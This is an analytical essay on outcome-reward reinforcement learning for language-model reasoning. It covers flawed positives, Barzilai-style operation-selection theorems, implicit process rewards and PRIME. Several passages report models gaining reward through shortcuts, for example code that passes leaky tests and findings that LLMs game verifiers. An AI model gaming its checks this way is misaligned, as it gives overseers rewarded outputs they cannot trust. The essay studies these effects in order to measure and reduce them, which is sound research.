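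This is good evidence that outcome rewards can select a reasoning strategy, and that the choice of problems influences which one they select. It is weaker evidence that they favor sound reasoning. Enumeration is slow but logically valid, since any string that passes the test is a solution, and a response can count as derivation and still contain bad arithmetic. When three quarters of the training problems had a single solution, the model used derivation even more often than with the equal mixture but was less accurate, partly because it made more errors in its derivations. Even with the equal mixture, accuracy on the length-changing functions averaged only 22%, up from 5%. The rewards also included partial credit and a small bonus for format, so they were not quite the 0-or-1 rewards of the theory.

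The collapse on harder problems is consistent with the mathematics. The policy gradient credited derivation on the training problems, and it contains no term for problems the model wasn't trained on.

### From a positive average to a higher probability

Wen and colleagues argue the last step of their theorem only in words. They write that the update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, and that the probability of a sound chain therefore increases. Whether this follows depends on how the update changes the probabilities.

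The conclusion does follow if each response's probability changes in proportion to its own advantage. This rule is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy's share of a population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Adding up the changes over all sound responses shows that p grows at a rate of p(1 − p)(α − β)/σ, which is positive whenever α > β.

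Ordinary gradient steps follow a different rule, and *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019), a paper on learning in games, compares the two. Suppose the model is just a table with one adjustable score, or *logit*, for each complete response, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Under the softmax policy gradient, a response's logit changes by its advantage multiplied by its current probability. Because of that extra factor, the logits of more common responses change more for the same advantage.

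The following counterexample to Wen and colleagues' last step is our own construction and doesn't come from either paper. A model has 31 possible responses to a problem:

- Ten are sound, with probability 0.05 each, and eight of them are correct.
- One is flawed but correct, with probability 0.30.
- Twenty are flawed and wrong, with probability 0.01 each.

Half the probability is on sound responses, so p = 0.5. Sound responses succeed at a rate of α = 0.8 and flawed ones at β = 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, so the mean reward is 0.7. The theorem's premise holds. Before division by σ ≈ 0.458, the average advantage is +0.1 for sound responses and −0.1 for flawed ones.

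For the gradient step, each logit changes by the response's probability times its advantage. The response's probability then changes by that same probability times the difference between its logit change and the average logit change, which is

0.4 × 0.015 − 0.1 × 0.035 + 0.3 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.007 = 0.0281.

The table gives the results per unit of step size, for a very small step. The last two columns are totals for all the responses in the row.

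| Responses | Advantage | Logit change, each | Probability change, gradient | Probability change, replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 sound, correct | +0.3 | +0.015 | −0.0052 | +0.12 |
| 2 sound, wrong | −0.7 | −0.035 | −0.0063 | −0.07 |
| 1 flawed, correct | +0.3 | +0.090 | +0.0186 | +0.09 |
| 20 flawed, wrong | −0.7 | −0.007 | −0.0070 | −0.14 |

The sound share rises at a rate of 0.05 under the replicator rule but falls at a rate of 0.01155 under the gradient, or about 0.025 after the division by σ. Even the eight sound, correct responses become less likely under the gradient. Their logits go up, but the flawed response's logit goes up six times as much, and the probabilities have to add up to 1. The success rate still improves, at a rate of 0.0133, so accuracy alone would not reveal the decline in the sound share.

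Further training makes this worse. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse gradient ascent on a softmax mixture of fixed behaviours. They prove that the probability of any behaviour with less than the best available reward falls to zero, and that when two behaviours earn the same reward, the one that starts more likely keeps increasing its lead over the other. In the counterexample, all nine correct responses earn the same reward, and the one with flawed reasoning starts six times as likely as any sound one. Its relative lead grows without limit because the updates shrink too slowly to stop it as the success rate approaches 1. If training followed the exact gradient indefinitely, the model's accuracy would approach 100% while its probability of reasoning soundly approached zero.

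The replicator rule limits how far the sound share can rise here, because it multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses by the same factor and so never changes their proportions. Sound responses start with 0.4 of the 0.7 probability on correct answers, so when the wrong responses have gone, the sound share is 0.4/0.7, or 57%, and the other 43% are flawed positives. Wen and colleagues' p would reach 1 only if α stayed above β throughout, but in this table both climb to 1, because training removes the wrong responses from each group.

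It is hard to say how much this matters for real models. A language model isn't a table of independent logits, and no long response has a probability close to 0.30. The closest real equivalent would be a short stock answer, perhaps a memorised result with an invented justification. The gradient is also biased towards whichever group has its probability concentrated on fewer responses, not towards flawed reasoning as such. If sound solutions follow one standard method while errors vary widely, the same bias makes sound reasoning grow faster. And if a single parameter in effect controls whether the model reasons soundly, with α and β fixed for that update, the sound share always rises when α > β. The theorem's conclusion therefore needs a further assumption, beyond α > β, about how probability is spread within each group.

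Shared parameters can also keep training from discouraging an action that lowers the chance of success, and there is experimental evidence of this in agents, which are models that act over many turns. In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) defend outcome rewards with nearly the same algebra as Wen and colleagues. An action that the model takes with probability q, and that lowers its chance of success by r, contributes an expected advantage of −qr(1 − q), so training should discourage it if it is more common in failures. In their experiments, pointless repetition of an action was more common in failed attempts, but it did not become less frequent with training. The share of repetitions that the model made consistently, in five out of ten trials, increased.

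Liu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the situations an agent faces. Its input barely changes from one turn to the next, so an update that makes a good action more likely in one situation can also make a bad action more likely in another. They checked this by taking one gradient step on a single example and measuring how the probabilities of actions in other examples changed. The effect is probably weaker in mathematics, because the agent tasks they examined were much more similar to one another than a set of school mathematics problems were.

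Their formula also suggests when such a spillover would outweigh the penalty. The expected penalty grows as a bad habit becomes more frequent, peaks at q = 0.5, and then weakens, so beyond that point steady reinforcement from similar examples can make the habit more common still. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a model in which bad actions are already rare, which is close to what Wen and colleagues advise for different reasons.

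## The view that training favours whatever reaches the answer

Wen and colleagues assume that sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning. Barzilai and colleagues let this depend on the problem and model, and work out what training does in each case. They conclude that RLVR "does not inherently recover a ground-truth chain of thought". Training strengthens a step only if the step makes an accepted answer more likely.

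### Reasoning as a choice among operations

In their model of reasoning, a solution has a fixed number of steps, S. At each step the language model picks one operation from a set, and the operation writes the next token. In long addition, an operation might add one column of digits. The language model learned the operations in pre-training, so reinforcement learning changes only how often it picks each one at each step. One sequence of operations, the *correct composition*, always produces an accepted answer, but other sequences may sometimes produce one too.

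The *task-advantage ratio* of an operation at a given step (Barzilai and colleagues call operations "tasks") is

ρ = P(success if the model picks the operation) / P(success if it picks another one).

Their training rule resamples each problem until a rollout succeeds and then makes that rollout more likely. Let q be the probability that the model picks the operation at this step, and let q⁺ be the share of successful rollouts in which it does. The average change in the operation's logit is proportional to q⁺ − q, so an operation gains if it is more common among the successes than among rollouts in general. By Bayes' rule, q/q⁺ is the overall success rate divided by the success rate with the operation, which works out as q + (1 − q)/ρ. Therefore

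q⁺ − q = q⁺ (1 − q)(1 − 1/ρ).

The factors q⁺ and 1 − q are never negative, so the sign of the change depends only on 1 − 1/ρ. Training favours the operation when ρ is above 1 and suppresses it when ρ is below 1. If the operation never succeeds, ρ is zero and the change is −q. This result is exact for the average update.

In the earlier example of 100 rollouts, 60 began with a sound step and 48 of those succeeded, while 12 of the other 40 did. The success rates are therefore 0.8 and 0.3, which gives ρ = 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. Rollouts with a sound start make up 60% of all rollouts but 80% of the 60 successes. Both sides of the equation equal 0.2.

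In this model, ρ exceeds 1 exactly when the operation's step advantage is positive on average over the texts that might precede it. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same comparison to a model it trains to call visual tools. It measures the incentive to call a tool as the chance of a correct answer with the call minus the chance without it.

Barzilai and colleagues simplify by assuming that the probability of picking an operation depends on the step number but not on the text written so far, and that learning at one step doesn't affect the choices at another.

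### When the correct operations win

Their positive theorem requires a margin, m. At every step, the correct operation must have a ratio of at least 1 + m, and every other operation must have a ratio below 1. This has to hold for the initial model and for any model that picks the correct operations at least as often. Training then reaches a success rate of 1 − ε, with high probability, after a number of updates

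T = C (1 + 1/m) S² log(S/k) / k²,

where C is a constant and k is the smallest of ε and the initial probabilities of the correct operations. Doubling the length of the solution roughly quadruples the number of updates, even though the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. A correct operation that the model rarely picks at the start makes k small and training slow.

The formula counts updates, and the batch size in the proof also grows as S². The total number of successful rollouts therefore grows roughly as S⁴, which is much faster than quadratic but far slower than exponential.

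Whether a useful margin exists depends on the problem. In Barzilai and colleagues' parity problem, the input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden subset of them. For each number in turn, the model either multiplies it into a running product or skips it. Even one wrong choice gives the product of the wrong subset, which matches the right answer on exactly half of all inputs. A correct choice therefore helps only if the other d − 1 choices are also correct, which has probability 1/2^(d−1) if the model chooses at random. Its success rate is then ½(1 + 1/2^(d−1)) after a correct choice and ½ after a wrong one, so the margin is 1/2^d.

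With 21 numbers, that is about one in a million. The average update is still in the right direction, but the theorem's bound on the number of updates is about a million times larger than with a big margin. The untrained model already gets half its answers right, almost always by multiplying the wrong subset of the numbers.

The contrasting case is a problem where each correct choice helps on its own. Suppose every wrong choice multiplies the chance of success by λ, which can be read as the chance of recovering from the error. The correct choice then has a ratio of 1/λ whatever happens at the other steps, and the margin, (1 − λ)/λ, doesn't shrink as solutions get longer. Barzilai and colleagues believe that language models' reasoning is closer to this case than to parity, because wrong steps usually lower the chance of a correct answer without ruining it. This is a judgement, and they leave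 open how to measure the ratio in real models.

The factor 1 + 1/m in the theorem equals 1/(1 − λ) here. It is 2 when the model recovers from half its errors, 10 when it recovers from 90% and 100 when it recovers from 99%. As before, better recovery means less pressure to avoid errors.

The theorem also shows less about soundness than the word "correct" suggests, because "correct" means only that an operation belongs to the reference composition. The theorem requires every other operation to have a ratio below 1, so it wouldn't apply if an invalid method reached the answer as reliably as the valid one.

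### A two-step problem with two outcomes

Barzilai and colleagues also construct a very small problem on which training can fail. The prompt is 1 or 2, with equal probability. The model takes two steps, writing either 1 (operation 1) or 2 (operation 2) at each. The checker accepts "1, 1" after either prompt, so choosing operation 1 twice always passes. It accepts "2, 2" only after the prompt 1, so choosing operation 2 twice passes half the time. It rejects all mixed answers.

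Let p be the probability of picking operation 1 at each step. If the model picks operation 1 at one step, it succeeds if it also picks operation 1 at the other, which has probability p. If it picks operation 2, it needs both operation 2 again and a favourable prompt, which together have probability (1 − p)/2. Picking operation 1 is therefore 2p/(1 − p) times as likely to lead to success as picking operation 2, and training favours operation 1 only if p > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3.

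| Initial p | Success with operation 1 | Success with operation 2 | Ratio for operation 1 | Initial success rate | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.67 | 34.4% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.33 | 34.0% | 100% |

The two models in the table start with almost the same accuracy, but the slightly better one ends up far worse. Below 1/3, each update lowers p, which lowers the ratio further, until the model always picks operation 2. Above 1/3, the same feedback favours operation 1. The proof takes the limit of very large batches, so sampling noise does not cause the failure.

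Wen and colleagues' premise holds in both rows. The correct chain always succeeds, and at p = 0.25 the other chains succeed 30% of the time. The correct chain has a positive average advantage, as their theorem states, but it still becomes less common. The model can make the pair "1, 1" more likely only by making each 1 more likely separately. But at p = 0.25, three quarters of the rollouts with a 1 at one step have a 2 at the other and fail.

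This failure depends on the model ignoring its first step, but a real language model can read what it has written. If it learned to repeat its first number, it would always succeed after a 1 and succeed half the time after a 2, so training would favour operation 1 at the first step. More generally, operation 1 loses at the first step only while the model follows it up correctly less than half as often as it correctly follows up operation 2. The failure is therefore best understood as a risk for methods that a model can start but not yet finish.

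### How flawed steps come to succeed

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, express the problem of flawed positives as a positive conditional entropy, meaning that the information available to the checker leaves some uncertainty about whether a response is correct. If 30% of correct answers rest on flawed reasoning, that uncertainty is about 0.88 bits per correct answer, out of a maximum of 1. They reduce it by giving a judge model a full reference solution to compare with the response, which is a form of process supervision.

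A final-answer reward might seem to be just a noisy reward for sound reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in reward checkers, counts a correct answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse the effect of such errors using J, the rate at which the checker accepts good responses minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. When J is positive, errors slow training but don't change where it ends. At J = 0.5, for example, training takes about twice as many steps as it would without errors. If "good" means sound, J is the gap between the success rates of sound and flawed chains in Wen and colleagues' premise, so as long as that gap is positive, rewarding some flawed chains would seem only to slow training.

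However, Rad and colleagues give every bad method the same false-positive rate, and their experiments on Python problems add synthetic noise to the rewards. Real flawed methods succeed at different rates. Suppose sound methods succeed 80% of the time and flawed ones 40% on average, but one flawed method succeeds 95% of the time. J is well above zero, yet the 95% method has the highest reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in their setting, every behaviour with less than the best available reward dies out, so this method would eventually displace all the others there. The average comparison can therefore favour sound reasoning even though the final outcome depends on the single most successful method.

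There are at least five ways for a flawed method to do this well.

#### Few possible answers

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions narrow the gap in reward between flawed and sound reasoning, and on hard questions they can reverse it. If a model's careful analysis usually leads it to a tempting wrong option, so that it is right only 20% of the time, guessing among four options does better, at 25%. Medical question banks are a likely setting for this. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter medical model with GRPO on multiple-choice questions alone, and they warn that this format may let models reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. Their rewards also covered format and reasoning quality, so their training isn't a pure test of outcome rewards.

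#### Remembered answers

If the model has seen a problem before, it can produce the answer whatever reasoning it writes first. Sound and flawed steps then lead to the correct answer about equally often, and neither gets much credit. Flawed steps get more credit than sound ones if the model sometimes makes a mistake while actually deriving the answer and so abandons a correct answer it had remembered.

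*Checking the Checkers* reports strong evidence of such memories. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard test set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. But remembered test problems only inflate measured accuracy, and memories affect the gradient only if they are of problems used in training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that researchers have observed the contamination only in evaluation sets such as MATH-500, and its own experiments used training problems absent from the model's listed training sources. It is therefore uncertain how much remembered answers distort training.

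#### Errors that cancel

The multiplication that reached 900 by way of 740 and 160 depended on two errors that cancelled, and the two-step problem has the same structure. A consistent misconception can make errors cancel systematically rather than by coincidence. For example, a model that always drops minus signs still gets the right product when it multiplies two negative numbers. Training may then credit the first error as well as the second, because the second reliably follows.

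The rhombus problem from Wen and colleagues' case studies is a documented instance of cancellation in a real model. A single case doesn't show that cancellation occurs often enough to become a habit.

#### Later correction of an earlier error

A model that makes a mistake and then fixes it receives full reward for both. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to put a cooled pot on a stove in a simulated household. In four attempts it washed the pot in a sink, which doesn't cool it. One attempt succeeded through later actions and three failed. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same situation, credited the washing with +4.13 in the successful attempt and −0.74 in each failed one. The average is about +0.48, so the update favoured an action that didn't help with the task. The paper's correction gives less weight to such comparisons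 when later events explain most of the variation, and it turned the average negative.

This is largely a problem of small samples, since one success in four attempts is weak evidence of the action's true value. With more data, an error that the model merely recovers from would usually prove harmless rather than useful. The error gains a lasting advantage only if it leads to something helpful, such as an absurd intermediate result that prompts the model to check all its work.

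#### A sound method that the model executes badly

Suppose a model begins with a sound step 60% of the time and succeeds in 70% of those attempts, because the method requires long calculations that it often gets wrong. It begins with a flawed step 40% of the time, perhaps a rule of thumb that fits most of the training problems, and succeeds in 90% of those. The overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.78. The sound start has an advantage of 0.70 − 0.78 = −0.08, and the flawed start has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.78 = +0.12. If the two success rates stay the same, training raises accuracy from 78% to 90% as the model stops using the sound start.

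The model might instead learn to carry out the sound method better. If the method's success rate rose from 70% to 95%, the signs would reverse. The improvement has to come before the method becomes rare, since the model practises it only in rollouts that use it. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that such improvement would occur. It found that training moved models towards reasoning patterns with higher success rates, while each pattern's success rate often stayed about the same.

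There is evidence that training drops legitimate methods in this way. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports earlier work finding that the base version of Qwen2.5 gained accuracy mainly by switching from reasoning in code to reasoning in ordinary language, unlike the specialised Qwen2.5-Math. Both methods are valid, and the value of using code evidently depended on the model. This is therefore an example of training selecting a method by its success rate, not of training favouring a flawed method.

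### Two limits that need no reversal

Even if sound reasoning always succeeds at least as often as flawed reasoning, outcome rewards can leave many flawed positives in place.

One reason is that all correct responses to a problem have the same advantage. Under the replicator rule, the ratio of correct responses with sound reasoning to those with flawed reasoning therefore never changes, as in the earlier example with 31 responses. If 30% of correct responses rely on flawed reasoning at the start, 30% still do once training has removed every wrong answer.

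Wen and colleagues' theorem can thus hold while some responses still reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, because those responses receive the same reward as correct responses with sound reasoning.

Under ordinary gradient steps, the most common correct response in that example pulled ahead of the other correct ones. Rad and colleagues give a general condition for this by grouping responses into methods and treating each method as having its own logit. A correct method's share of the correct responses then grows only if it exceeds the sum of the squared shares of all the correct methods. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the threshold is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so only the most common method gains, whether or not it is sound. If each update also penalises moving away from the current policy, their analysis gives the replicator rule again and the shares stay fixed.

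Coding offers an empirical parallel, since incomplete tests sometimes accept bad programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), programs that passed the training tests but failed a stricter set made up 8.82% of the rewarded rollouts, and their share stayed roughly flat during training. An audit found that just under half of these programs were wrong, while the rest failed the stricter tests for other reasons, such as timeouts or defects in the tests themselves. The fixed-ratio argument predicts a flat share among responses that earn full reward. But wrong code that passes its tests is not quite the same as flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer, so this evidence for the mechanism is indirect.

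The other limit is saturation. Groups in which every rollout is correct contribute no update, so they can't favour the sound rollouts. At a success rate of 95%, about 66% of groups of eight are already entirely correct, and at 99% about 92% are. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds in simulation that the share of groups with no signal rises towards one as the model learns to solve its problems.

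*EP-GRPO* (2026) measured the effect in a real run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight rollouts. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.8% had groups with identical rewards, rising from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. These figures include groups in which every rollout failed, so they don't show how much of the lost signal came from groups in which every rollout succeeded.

Rad and colleagues find that learning also slows before it stops. With a perfect checker, the rate at which wrong answers disappear is proportional to [x(1 − x)]^1.5, where x is the share of answers that are wrong. Progress is about a twelfth as fast when 5% of answers are wrong as when 50% are.

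Some methods avoid the zero advantages. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes giving every correct response +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group. This provides a signal when the whole group fails. But once the model always succeeds, it can't correct the remaining flaws, because every response earns +1 and a constant reward produces zero gradient on average, for the same reason that subtracting V changed nothing in the derivation.

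### Whether sound methods win because they transfer

These arguments mostly concern one problem at a time, but a model trains on thousands of problems with the same parameters. Updates from problems it still fails can change how it reasons on problems it has mastered. Defenders of outcome rewards therefore have a good argument that a sound method receives more credit overall than a shortcut, because it works on many more problems.

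Suppose the sound but badly executed method succeeds 70% of the time on every problem, while the flawed rule of thumb succeeds 90% of the time on 40% of the training problems and only 20% of the time on the rest. The rule of thumb then succeeds 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48% of the time overall, so the sound method now has the advantage. This assumes that the model chooses between the methods in the same way on every problem. If it can tell the two kinds of problem apart, it can learn to use the rule of thumb where that works and the sound method elsewhere.

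The threshold in Barzilai and colleagues' example also depends on the mix of problems. If applying operation 2 twice gives the correct final answer on a fraction f of prompts, training favours operation 1 when p exceeds f/(1 + f). The threshold is the original 1/3 at f = 0.5 but only about 9% at f = 0.1, so even a model that seldom picks the correct operation can learn to use it. Pang and Wang's string-inversion results fit this pattern: derivation became much more common when they added problems on which guessing almost never worked.

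Removing the shortcut's reward isn't enough if the sound method never earns one either. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task in which the model sees a starting point and the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, and has to find the end of the chain that contains the starting point. The reward depends only on the final answer. The model can reach it by following the links one at a time, or by moving back and forth along the chain for any number of steps first.

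Policy gradient provably learns the direct method if enough training examples start near the end of a chain, where a few correct moves suffice. The learned method works from any starting point, including ones much further away. If the share of easy examples vanishes, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training. The proof covers a single-layer linear Transformer under several technical assumptions. The two methods it compares differ in efficiency, since wandering also reaches a correct answer eventually and makes no invalid inference. The result shows that a method learned from final answers can transfer, and that easy problems may make it learnable.

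Training on easy problems can also spread the wrong method to other problems. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that once models solve some problems often, they tend to apply the same strategies to others, at the expense of behaviours they had learned before. If a model solves most of the easy problems with a shortcut, this transfer works against sound reasoning.

The reply is therefore strongest when the shortcut fails on much of the training set, the model can't tell in advance where it will fail, and the sound method already succeeds on some problems. A checker can also make the reward depend on transfer. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that checking answers only on the original problem encouraged shortcuts that did not transfer, while checking them on a logically equivalent version removed the incentive to use such shortcuts.

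## The view that outcome-trained models already contain step-level rewards

Step scores would deal with flawed positives more directly, if they could be obtained without paying for step labels. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that a model trained to tell correct responses from wrong ones already provides step scores. If the model's score for a response takes a particular form, it splits into one number per step, measuring how that step changed the expected outcome.

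The meaning of "process reward" has shifted. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used it for the correctness of a step as judged by people. They collected about 800,000 human step labels and found that a scorer trained on them picked out correct solutions better than one trained on outcomes. Math-Shepherd later replaced the human judges with Monte Carlo estimates of a step's value. Yuan and colleagues define the process reward as the change in expected outcome from one step to the next, which is a kind of step advantage. Even a perfect version of their reward would therefore measure a step's usefulness rather than its correctness.

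### Reading step scores from two models' probabilities

The method needs two language models, a frozen reference model π₀ and a copy π₁ that training adjusts. The score of a complete response y is

r(y) = β log [π₁(y) / π₀(y)],

where β is a positive constant. Training raises r(y) for correct responses and lowers it for wrong ones. One way to do this is to pass r(y) through a logistic function and treat the result as the predicted probability that the response is correct.

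Both models generate text from left to right, so each probability is a product over steps and r(y) is a sum over steps. Let Uₜ be the sum over the first t steps. The reward for step t is Uₜ − Uₜ₋₁, which is β times the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for that step.

To see what Uₜ means, fix the first t steps and let the reference model finish the response in every possible way. For each continuation c,

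exp(r(y)/β) = exp(Uₜ/β) × π₁(c)/π₀(c).

The first factor is the same for every continuation. The average of the second over the reference model's continuations is the sum of π₀(c) × π₁(c)/π₀(c), which is just the sum of π₁(c), or 1. Therefore

Uₜ = β log E₀[exp(r(y)/β)],

where E₀ is the average over the reference model's continuations. This is a *soft value*. It resembles the ordinary average of r(y) but gives extra weight to the best continuations. Yuan and colleagues prove that it always lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. For a fixed r, it approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks.

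Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, had already found a version of this for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. They start from a model that maximizes reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for drifting from the reference. For the best such model π\*,

β log [π\*(a | s) / π₀(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s),

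where r(s, a) is any reward for the step itself, s′ is the text after the step, and V\* is the soft value of the true reward. With an outcome reward, r(s, a) is zero until the end, so each earlier log-ratio equals the change in soft value. Adding up the whole response gives

R = V\*(s₀) + the sum of the log-ratios.

The starting value V\*(s₀) cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. Yuan and colleagues showed that paired responses aren't necessary, and that the partial sums mean the same thing whichever loss function is used to train π₁.

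### A numerical case

In the earlier example of 100 rollouts, 60% began with a sound step and succeeded 80% of the time, while 40% began with a flawed step and succeeded 30% of the time. Suppose the reference model behaves this way, the reward is 1 or 0, and β = 1. The ideal trained model multiplies the probability of every correct response by e, about 2.72, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The probability of a sound start rises from 0.6 to 0.7015, and the probability of a flawed start falls from 0.4 to 0.2985. The step rewards are log(0.7015/0.6) = +0.156 and log(0.2985/0.4) = −0.293.

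The table compares these with other choices of β.

| β | Soft value at start | After sound step | After flawed step | Reward, sound | Reward, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.300 | +0.200 | −0.300 |
| 10 | 0.612 | 0.808 | 0.311 | +0.196 | −0.301 |
| 1 | 0.709 | 0.865 | 0.416 | +0.156 | −0.293 |
| 0.05 | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.940 | +0.014 | −0.035 |

The top row gives the ordinary step values and advantages. The signs are right in every row, but a small β shrinks the rewards towards zero, because nearly any position from which success is possible gets a value close to 1. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.05, but their fitted scores aren't restricted to the range from 0 to 1, so the bottom row doesn't predict their scores.

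They also argue that a soft value should be more accurate than sampled labels. They write that marking a step as correct if any continuation succeeds overestimates its value, while using the share of successes underestimates it on hard problems, where the model rarely finds a solution. The soft value falls between the two, but that doesn't make it accurate. In the example, the share of successes is exactly the reference model's chance of success, and the soft value is too high in every case.

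### What the proof leaves open

The proof assumes nothing about π₁ except that its probabilities add up to 1, so the identity holds for any two language models, even if π₁ is untrained or was trained on unrelated text. In each case, Uₜ is the soft value of r, the score that π₁ assigns. Uₜ is informative about correctness only if r(y) is high for correct responses and low for wrong ones across all the continuations that the reference model might write, not only the responses in the training set.

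The form of the score makes a perfect fit impossible. At the start of a response U is zero, so exp(r/β) must average exactly 1 over the reference model's responses to any problem. If half of those responses are correct, the average score of a correct response can't exceed β log 2. With β = 0.05 that is 0.035, which the logistic function converts to a predicted probability of about 51%. Training can bring this probability much closer to 100% for the responses in the training data by making those exact texts more probable, but this is memorization and is little evidence about how other continuations would score.

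One result in the paper suggests that the fit was poor. If every correct response scored higher than every wrong one, π₁ would be the reference model reweighted towards correct answers, so it would solve more problems. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 45.2% for the reference model to 25.8% after training with the DPO loss and 28.6% with the logistic one. This argument is exact only if responses are sampled from the models' full distributions, but a fall this large is hard to reconcile with a good fit. Training with a fourth loss, KTO, raised accuracy slightly, to 46.6%, but produced the worst scorer of the four.

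The scores were nevertheless useful for choosing among finished solutions. Yuan and colleagues trained on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, then had three language models write up to 64 candidate solutions to each test problem. They ranked each candidate by its lowest step score. The chosen solutions were correct 50.4% of the time on average with the DPO loss and 48.4% with the logistic loss. Their own version of Math-Shepherd reached 47.8% and needed about 39 times as much computation as the logistic version.

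But the reference model's raw probabilities already gave 45.8% without any reward training. Dropping the reference model from the ratio when scoring also barely reduced performance. The theorem is about the ratio, so this success in ranking isn't much evidence for the interpretation of the step scores based on the theorem.

### PRIME

A step scorer that needs only outcome labels is attractive for reinforcement learning because the checker produces those labels anyway. A fixed scorer tends to become unreliable as the policy learns to exploit its mistakes, and refreshing it with new step labels every round would be far too expensive. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built a method called PRIME on this idea. The policy, the scorer and the reference model all start as the same model. Each round then works as follows:

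1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 problems, and a checker grades the answers.
2. The algorithm discards problems that are too easy or too hard.
3. The scorer and reference model assign a log-ratio reward to every token.
4. The scorer learns from the new outcome labels.
5. The policy update gives each token the sum of the step rewards from that point onward plus the outcome reward, both measured against the other responses to the same problem.

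At first the scorer is identical to the reference model, so every step reward is zero. The rewards become nonzero only as the scorer learns from the policy's successes and failures.

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with outcome rewards alone, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on worked solutions. After 240 training steps, average accuracy on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks had risen from 28.8% to 41.0% with PRIME and to 36.9% without it. After 592 steps, the PRIME model averaged 43.9%. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, but each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so it needed about half the time. Updating the scorer during training was essential because a frozen one became steadily less accurate.

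In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found smaller and less consistent gains from PRIME on other models. PRIME scored 15.2% against 14.5% for outcome-only GRPO on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 34.4% against 33.5% on one with 8 billion. It scored lower than GRPO on two small Llama models, with 3.9% against 4.2% on one and 9.2% against 9.8% on the other.

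It's tempting to credit PRIME's gains to better information about individual steps, but the algebra points elsewhere. Without discounting, the step rewards from step t to the end add up to r(y) minus the value of U just before step t. That earlier value depends only on text already written, so it drops out of the average gradient for the same reason that V did. What remains is R + r(y), a single number for the whole response. (PRIME's baseline also grows with the number of tokens still to come, which adds a dependence on length.)

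An experiment by Cui and colleagues happens to isolate r(y), the learned score for a complete response. One version used U only as a baseline, which gives a credit of R − U. The other also added the future step rewards, which gives R + r(y) − U, and did much better. The versions differ only by r(y), so the improvement came from that score.

Under GRPO, all correct responses to a problem have the same advantage, including flawed positives, which reach the correct answer through incorrect reasoning. PRIME can favour some correct responses over others because r(y) differs between them, but it is unknown whether it favours the sound ones. Cui and colleagues mention flawed positives as a reason to want denser rewards, but their results measure accuracy, not whether the reasoning is sound.

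### Whether the scores find errors

Rafailov and colleagues found an early sign that such scores might locate mistakes. They took a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the "entry level position" to a "management position". The token rewards of a DPO-trained model changed at both edits and barely moved elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues describe these observations as qualitative and call for larger-scale study. Checking a summary against its source is also different from checking a derivation.

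ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution, is a better test. Its F1 score balances performance on solutions with errors against performance on those without. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) retrained Yuan's method on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and compared it with other scorers.

| Scorer | Training signal | ProcessBench F1 |
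|---|---|---|
| Yuan's method, Qwen3-4B, 3,200 solutions | outcomes | 26.7 |
| Yuan's method, Qwen3-4B, 197,000 solutions | outcomes | 41.5 |
| SCAN, Qwen3-4B | sampled continuations | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Lightman's labels | human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, simply asked to check the steps | none | 63.8 |

Even after training on 197,000 solutions, the implicit scorer was more than 20 points worse than the same model asked to check the solution in words. But at choosing the best of eight candidate solutions, it scored 68.8%, close to SCAN's 69.2%, while majority voting scored 67.8%.

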